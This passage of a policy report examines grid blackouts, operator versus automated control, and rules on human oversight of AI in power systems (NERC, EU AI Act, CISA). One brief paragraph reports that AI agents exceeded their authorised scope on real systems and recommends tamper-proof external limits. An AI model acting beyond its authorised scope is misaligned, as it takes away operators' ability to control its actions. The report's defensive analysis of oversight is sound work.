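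Spain's energy minister, Sara Aagesen, said that disconnections like these happened "without technical justification", according to Strategic Energy. EPRI offers a possible technical reason for some of them. The voltage rose so fast, by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds in places, that transformers might not have adjusted in time, leaving a dangerously high voltage on their lower-voltage side. A relay could then have correctly protected its own transformer and still made the blackout more likely. Under either explanation, automatic devices that responded only to local conditions helped turn a voltage problem into a collapse.

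The emergency schemes couldn't stop the blackout. They disconnected customers as designed when the frequency fell, but their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers helps the frequency but also reduces the load on the lines, which can raise the voltage. EPRI thinks this may have made the overvoltage worse. The direct-current link to France also kept exporting power until 12:33:24, in the constant-power mode that had made sense during the oscillations.

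A similar scheme had suited an earlier event, on 24 July 2021, when the Iberian Peninsula lost its connection to the rest of Europe for about an hour. Automatic load cuts could solve the resulting shortage of imported power, and although some customers lost power, the grid didn't collapse. The *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe*, from ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, concluded that small generators on local networks must not trip during a disturbance, but rooftop solar systems tripped again in 2025.

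In Ohio in 2003, the relay on the Sammis-Star line measured a high current and a low voltage, as it would during a distant short circuit. There was no short circuit, but the relay disconnected the line and the cascade spread.

All these devices followed fixed rules, so their failures don't show that a learned controller would have failed too. Such a controller could combine measurements from many places and might have recognised that more load cuts would raise the voltage. But ENTSO-E calls the 2025 blackout the first of its kind in Europe, so historical data would have contained no example to learn from. EPRI also reports that Spain had high voltages for several years before the blackout, and a model trained on data from those years might have learned to treat high voltages as normal. Simulated examples could help only if someone thought to simulate this kind of collapse.

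### When operators kept the grid running

Texas came close to a complete blackout during a winter storm on 15 February 2021. Power stations failed in the cold faster than ERCOT could replace them, and its operators ordered utilities to disconnect customers in several steps. Even so, the frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for four minutes and 23 seconds. After nine minutes at that level, more power stations could have disconnected to avoid damage, and ERCOT warned afterwards that the whole grid might then have collapsed.

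The frequency bottomed out at 59.302 Hz, just above the 59.3 Hz at which automatic load cuts would have started, so the operators' orders stopped the fall, not the automatic scheme. Without those orders, the automatic cuts might still have prevented a collapse. But the operators recognised a growing shortage and acted before the frequency reached the threshold.

They succeeded, but at the worst point utilities had cut about 20,000 MW of demand, and more than 200 people died in the storm. The US energy regulator and NERC found in *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central United States* (2021) that the cuts had also hit natural gas facilities that supplied power stations, because most of those facilities weren't registered as critical. Human control didn't supply this missing information, because an operator can protect a gas plant or a hospital only if someone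 has told them which circuit it is on.

PJM's order to cut power to customers during the 2022 windstorm may also have been a success, although it is hard to prove that the order prevented a cascading failure. In both cases, operators had minutes to act and used a familiar remedy.

People also have to restart a grid after it collapses. In 2025, Spanish engineers restarted some power stations without outside supply and built small separate grids, or islands, around them, while power from France and Morocco re-energised other areas. Several islands failed, partly because solar plants reconnected in ways operators couldn't control. Phone systems failed at some distributors and power stations. Spain's transmission grid was fully back at about 4:00 the next morning, more than 15 hours after the collapse.

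Software could help plan a restart, but the job also requires finding out what still works and agreeing with many companies on what to do next. If the out-of-the-loop problem has weakened operators' skills, a grid company can't simply hand the work back to the software, which may have lost its data. The panel recommended joint restoration training at least every three years. EPRI notes that Europe has no common requirement for operators to train on simulators.

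### How far the objection from speed holds

The objection that people are too slow is correct for the last stage of both blackouts, but people could have acted earlier in both.

| Time available | Ohio, 2003 | Spain, 2025 | What could have helped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hours or longer | Trim trees | Schedule another voltage-controlling unit | Better planning and checks |
| 10 to 60 minutes | Cut 1,500 MW near Cleveland | Reconnect reactors | An accurate picture for operators, or software that acts |
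| About a minute | Too late for most operators | Connect reactors as voltage climbs | Automatic switching |
| Seconds | Limit the spread | Keep plants connected and absorbing | Local controls and correct relay settings |

The bottom two rows support more automation, but not a program that takes over the operator's whole job. A voltage-triggered reactor or a properly set relay does one narrow task under rules that engineers can test beforehand.

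The dispute over AI mostly concerns the second row. An operator with a clear display of voltage margins might have made good use of the ten minutes before the Spanish surge. Software allowed to connect reactors would have used that time more reliably, if its designers had programmed it to restore the margin after an oscillation. It could also have switched reactors in and out repeatedly as the voltage swung, so it would need delays and limits. Simulations with operators could compare the two arrangements on that day's data, including the oscillations.

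In Ohio, a program that could respond instantly but relied on the failed alarm system's data would have done nothing, just like the operators, because it would have lacked the right information.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their authorised scope on real computer systems. A grid company that gives an agent switching rights should therefore enforce the limits on those rights in separate equipment that the agent can't alter, instead of relying on the agent's instructions.

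### What incident reports leave out

Investigators study failures far more often than they study interventions that prevented one. In Europe, an expert panel investigates only incidents in the two most serious classes. If an operator prevents an overvoltage by reconnecting a reactor in time, the action appears in a log but not in a public report.

Public reports cover failures rather than successes, which can distort a comparison between people and software. Suppose operators face 1,000 dangerous situations and handle 990 of them, while software would have handled 980. Public reports would describe the ten human failures and none of the software's 20, because nobody was using it. Readers might conclude that people were the weak point, although they had done better. The same bias affects relays, which clear many faults correctly but attract attention when they get one wrong.

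Hindsight makes warning signs look clearer than they were. Anyone who knows about the surge at 12:32 can see that Spain needed more reactors connected at 12:22. Even whether the morning was normal depends on which limit is used. According to ENTSO-E's slides, the early voltage changes were within the normal range, which in Spain went up to 435 kV, while EPRI says that voltages in many places entered the emergency range.

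The parties to an investigation may also have money or reputations at stake. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations in Spain, paid for EPRI's review, which raises hard questions about the grid company's actions and tools. Red Eléctrica, the grid company, says in its own account that its reactors worked correctly, and it blames a lack of dynamic control by certain generators. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, by the British energy research centre UKERC, places part of the responsibility on the rules and processes, and describes the conditions as challenging but manageable. ENTSO-E's panel is the best source for the sequence of events, but it had trouble getting good data from several Spanish distributors and generating companies.

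Claims about what would have prevented a blackout depend on simulations. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reactive power margins could have stopped the Spanish cascade, but they can't show whether an operator with a better display would have noticed the small margin, believed it and acted within ten minutes.

Grid companies could fill part of this gap by recording near misses. Each time an operator cleared a dangerous overload or voltage problem, the company could save the state of the grid, simulate what would have happened without the action, and test what its AI tool would have recommended. After a few years, the company would have hundreds of successes and failures to compare instead of a handful of disasters.

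## Law and grid rules: who must hold decision authority

A grid company can hand decisions to software only as far as the law allows, even if a log of near misses shows that the software decides better than people. The binding rules in North America and the European Union require companies to keep the grid secure and employ competent people, but mostly do not specify whether a person must approve each action. They therefore allow more automated decision-making than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests.

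### What NERC's standards require

NERC's standards become mandatory in the United States when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and a violation can cost a company more than $1 million a day. FERC's *Order No. 817* (2015) approved rewritten versions of two families of standards. The TOP family covers transmission operations, and the IRO family covers reliability coordinators, which oversee the grid across many companies.

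The central duty is in NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard (TOP-001-6), which requires each transmission operator, here meaning a company, to keep its area reliable "via its own actions or by issuing Operating Instructions". IRO-001-4, which NERC filed with FERC in 2015, gives reliability coordinators a similar duty. Companies must comply with a coordinator's instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements.

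NERC's glossary defines an Operating Instruction as a command by operating personnel, so an AI program can't issue one by itself. An operator's phone call ordering a power station to generate 103 MW more is an Operating Instruction. But a company's "own actions" don't have to be carried out by a person. If software opens a breaker that the company controls, that is arguably the company's own action. An automatic signal to another company's power station is harder to classify, although dispatch software already sends such signals every few minutes.

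The PER standards, which cover personnel, come closest to guaranteeing a human role. PER-003 requires companies to staff their real-time positions with certified system operators, so a company can't leave the control room empty, but it doesn't list the decisions those operators must make. An older standard, PER-001, required companies to give operating personnel the responsibility and authority to act in real time, but NERC retired it as part of the same rewrite. TOP-001 still gives system operators a narrower power by requiring companies to let them approve planned outages of monitoring and control equipment. An operator could use this power to stop engineers from taking down a monitoring tool during a storm.

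One standard requires automatic load shedding when the frequency falls, and another, EOP-011, requires emergency plans to include manual load shedding under operators' control.

| Standard | What it requires | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TOP-001, IRO-001 | The company or coordinator acts or gives instructions | Whether a person approves each action |
| PER-003 | Certified people in real-time positions | Which decisions they make |
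| PER-005 | Training, with simulated emergencies at some companies | Practice at catching bad AI advice |
| EOP-011 | Load cuts that operators can control | Whether software may choose the customers |
| TOP-010 | A monitor that tells operators when alarm software fails | Warnings about a model that runs but gives bad advice |

The last of these addresses the silent alarm failure in Ohio. None of the six standards in the table forbids software from sending a command to equipment. NERC's white paper recommends that operators have the final input, but it is guidance, and a company could ignore it without violating a standard.

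Audits don't establish how carefully an operator reviewed an action before approving it. In a draft worksheet for auditors of TOP-001-6, NERC (2020) lists dated operator logs among the evidence that a company acted. A log can show when an operator approved an action, but the entry could be the same whether the operator took eight seconds or reviewed the action carefully. Many utilities also keep poor records of what their AI systems did.

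### When engineers update a model

NERC's critical infrastructure protection standards govern changes to important computer systems. They apply mainly to equipment whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. A program that switches lines in real time would qualify. A day-ahead planning program might not, depending on how the company connects it to other systems.

For the more important systems, the standard CIP-010 requires the company to keep a record of the operating system, applications, custom software, open network ports and security patches. The company must authorise and document any change to that record, then check that its security controls still work. At the most critical control centres, it must also test the change first.

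This suits a program that gets a new version twice a year. But engineers can change a learned model without touching its code, by retraining it on last month's data and replacing only the file of numerical weights. It is unclear whether new weights count as a change to custom software. If they do, a model that adjusts itself after every decision could never have a settled record. If they don't, the advice operators receive could change without a formal review.

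In either case the required checks concern cybersecurity. A retrained model could pass them all and still recommend worse remedies for line B. A grid company would also need its own test, such as running the old and new versions on the same past cases. Suppose the old version solves 470 of 500 saved congestion problems and the new one solves 480. Despite its higher total, the new version may fail on 15 problems that the old one solved, while solving 25 that the old one couldn't. Operators who had learned when to trust the old version wouldn't expect those 15 failures.

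### When the EU AI Act applies

Like NERC's rules, European grid law places the main duty on companies. The EU's guideline on transmission system operation makes each transmission operator responsible for security in its own area and requires it to train and certify the employees who run the grid in real time.

The EU's 2024 AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The Act defines a safety component as one that has a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. For critical infrastructure, its introductory recitals give a narrower description, covering systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. One example is a system that monitors water pressure.

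A program that chooses remedies for congestion could fit one description but not the other. Its failure could black out a city, which fits the definition. But the narrower description would exclude the program if the grid relied on it in daily operation. The Act would then cover a machine-learning alarm that monitors the grid but not a machine-learning program that runs it. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but can't override its articles, so a regulator or court could apply the broader definition.

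Some tools may be excluded or exempt for other reasons. The Act covers software that infers how to produce its outputs, not software that only follows rules written by people. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also exclude some established methods of mathematical optimisation. The Act exempts a listed system if it only does a narrow procedural or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence a decision, though its provider must document that assessment. Under these rules, the kinds of tools in use or in testing might be classified as follows.

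| Tool | Likely position | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day-ahead planner like GridOptions | Possibly not AI under the Act | Uses search and a shortest-path calculation, with no machine learning |
| Chatbot that looks up operating rules | Probably not high-risk | Prepares for a decision someone else makes |
| Forecast of battery charge | Probably not high-risk | Informs decisions but doesn't directly protect anything |
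| Learned program that ranks remedies for line B | Unclear | Depends on how broadly "safety component" applies |
| Learned program that switches reactors to prevent a voltage surge | Probably high-risk | Directly protects the grid |

The tool that Leyli-abadi and colleagues call the first AI tool in a transmission control room may not legally be an AI system.

### What Article 14 requires of human oversight

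Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. In proportion to the risk and the system's autonomy, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for signs of malfunction;
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations;
- interpret its output correctly;
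- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system in a safe state.

Article 14 doesn't list approval before each action, so a human on the loop could satisfy it. The article is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. At least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators could have written a similar rule for electricity but didn't.

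The law names automation bias, which is unusual, but it only requires providers to enable awareness of it. A provider could try to meet this duty with a warning in the manual. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, people who were only warned checked less than people who had practised with an aid that failed.

Switching off a congestion program leaves the grid in its current arrangement, which may stop being secure as flows change. To meet the duty to provide a safe stop, a provider would therefore have to supply a fallback as well as an off switch.

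A separate article of the Act requires the company using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An operator who has to check 30 recommendations in an hour, with 24 minutes of that hour taken up by other duties, arguably lacks that support, but the Act sets no minimum time for a check.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as lifts and toys. Systems already in service when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. A company could therefore install a tool in 2027 and run it for years outside these rules, though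 it isn't obvious how much retraining would count as a significant change.

### What security agencies advise

The firmest official statement about human approval is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary advice from nine agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart. Operational technology, which includes a grid's control systems, means computers that monitor or control physical equipment.

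The agencies advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice. They also say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". By safety they mean physical harm to people or property, so cutting power to a hospital would be a safety decision, but shifting a battery's output to save money might not be. The agencies don't ban AI control without a human in the loop, and they don't say how large or how fast an action can be before a person should approve it.

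To make oversight work, CISA and its partners recommend that staff learn to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate voltage reading. They also advise companies to decide in advance how poor the output must be before they return to conventional automation or manual control. Companies should log the AI's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish them from a person's.

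Under the guidance, companies should also compare a tool's false alarms with the number of real problems. Suppose a tool examines 10,000 states of the grid, of which ten are dangerous. It flags nine of the dangerous states and 1 percent of the safe ones, which makes about 100 false alarms. Because about 92 percent of the warnings would be false, an operator would learn from experience to ignore them all, and would then miss the nine dangers the tool had found.

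The agencies prefer designs in which the control system pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no permanent connection back in. A tool that only advises can work this way because it needs only a copy of the data and a screen, but a program that sends its own instructions needs a route into the control system, which an attacker could use. This is a reason to require human approval that doesn't depend on good human judgement. Even an operator who approves advice too quickly keeps the AI separate from the control system, although an attacker who corrupted the advice could still exploit that habit.

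The agencies' advice on skill is less convincing. They say human oversight keeps people trained for emergencies, but they also warn that relying heavily on AI can erode manual skills. Merely confirming the AI's answers probably won't preserve those skills.

### What New York and Connecticut want to know

State regulators are still finding out what AI utilities use. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* reports that a New York order of 17 September 2026 requires utilities to report twice a year on the types of AI they use and what they use them for. The commission will use the reports to decide what further regulation it needs. Its chairman, Rory Christian, said some uses might bring net benefits, while a department official, Dennis DiBari, called a possible failure or misconfiguration "a new risk category". The first reports are due by about 16 November 2026, and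 National Grid has said it will supply its inventory.

The order makes reporting compulsory but doesn't settle who should decide. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, calls the inquiry an audit, though at this stage the companies describe their own systems. The inquiry may also miss the state's most important control room, because New York's grid is balanced by a separate, federally regulated organisation that is not a utility. Regular reports could reveal changes that a single inventory would miss, such as software that starts by advising operators and later takes control, as Google's cooling software did.

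In Connecticut, Attorney General William Tong and Consumer Counsel Claire Coleman petitioned the utility regulator on 13 October 2026 to open a similar review. They want utilities to report each AI system's purpose, level of human oversight and governing policies, according to Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe*. The proposed scope includes grid operations, storm response and forecasting. The petition cites statements about AI by the utility companies Avangrid and Eversource (Keller, 2026). The petition creates no duty for utilities unless the regulator acts on it.

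Tong and Coleman's examples mostly concern forecasts. Greenwich Free Press reports their claim that recent California wildfires were ten times bigger than a utility's AI had predicted. They also say that conventional models reportedly predicted a storm in February better than AI models did, though they don't know whether any utility in the region had used AI for it. These examples are reasons to check forecasts, but they are little evidence of whether operators catch bad advice.

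Regulators who ask about the "level of human oversight" could also get an uninformative answer. A utility could truthfully write "human in the loop" whether its operators studied each recommendation or approved them all in seconds. Regulators would learn more by asking about workload, approval times and rejected advice.

### Does a named approver make responsibility real?

Under NERC's standards, the company is answerable to regulators whether a person or a program chose the action. Naming an operator is therefore worthwhile only if it does more than make the company accountable.

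An operator with recognised authority can refuse a bad recommendation during an emergency without first finding a manager. An operator who has to explain a decision later, and could lose a job and a certificate over it, also has a reason to examine it carefully. After an accident, investigators can ask that person what they knew at the time, including from phone calls and field reports that the software never received.

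But the named person may have had very little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. She argues that the operator takes the blame for a system they only partly controlled, which protects the system and its makers.

This could happen with the wrong rating for line B. The operator has 72 seconds to review a recommendation, and it passes the simulator's check, but the line could still overload because its true rating is lower.

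| Who | What they controlled | Chance of catching the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment owner | The rating itself | Good, from records of the line |
| Engineers who maintain the grid model | Data that the software uses | Good, by comparing it with the owner's records |
| Software supplier | Checks on incoming data | Some, if the rating looked implausible |
| Manager | The operator's workload | Indirect, by leaving time for checks |
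| Operator on shift | Final approval | Almost none, because the simulator has the same rating |

Disciplining the operator would not prevent the next wrong rating. If a field crew had phoned to report damage to line B and the operator had approved the plan anyway, blame would be much fairer, even though the approval on the screen would look the same. How fair the blame is depends on whether the operator had the information, time and freedom to refuse.

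Freedom to refuse depends partly on how a company treats mistakes. As an illustration, suppose an operator expects blame for 90 percent of the bad outcomes that follow an override, but only 30 percent of those that follow the software's advice. Let q be the chance that the advice fails and r the chance that the operator's own remedy fails. An operator who wanted only to avoid blame would override the software when

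0.9r < 0.3q, or q > 3r

So operators would follow the software unless its advice was more than three times as likely to fail as their own remedy. Accountability would then encourage automation bias. A company could reduce this effect by reviewing accepted advice as strictly as overrides and by protecting operators who reasonably explain why they refused advice.

Removing the approver could make it even harder to assign responsibility, because the supplier, the modelling team and the managers could each blame the others. A company could instead assign responsibility to specific people, as is done with engineers and the settings of protective relays. It could name the engineer who approves each version of a model, the manager responsible for operators' workload, and the operator responsible for acting on what they know during the shift. NERC's rules allow this division because the legal duty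 stays with the company.

None of this guarantees compensation for customers. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court ruled that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which largely protects it from lawsuits over the 2021 storm. From December 2026, new EU product-liability rules will treat software as a product, so a supplier could be liable if a defect injured someone or damaged a household's property. Those rules would be less help to a business that lost only a day's sales.

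Simulator sessions that include deliberately bad AI advice can show in advance whether it is fair to hold operators responsible for what they approve. If most certified operators approve the bad advice under their usual workload and time limit, the company has little basis for blaming an operator who later approves bad advice on shift.
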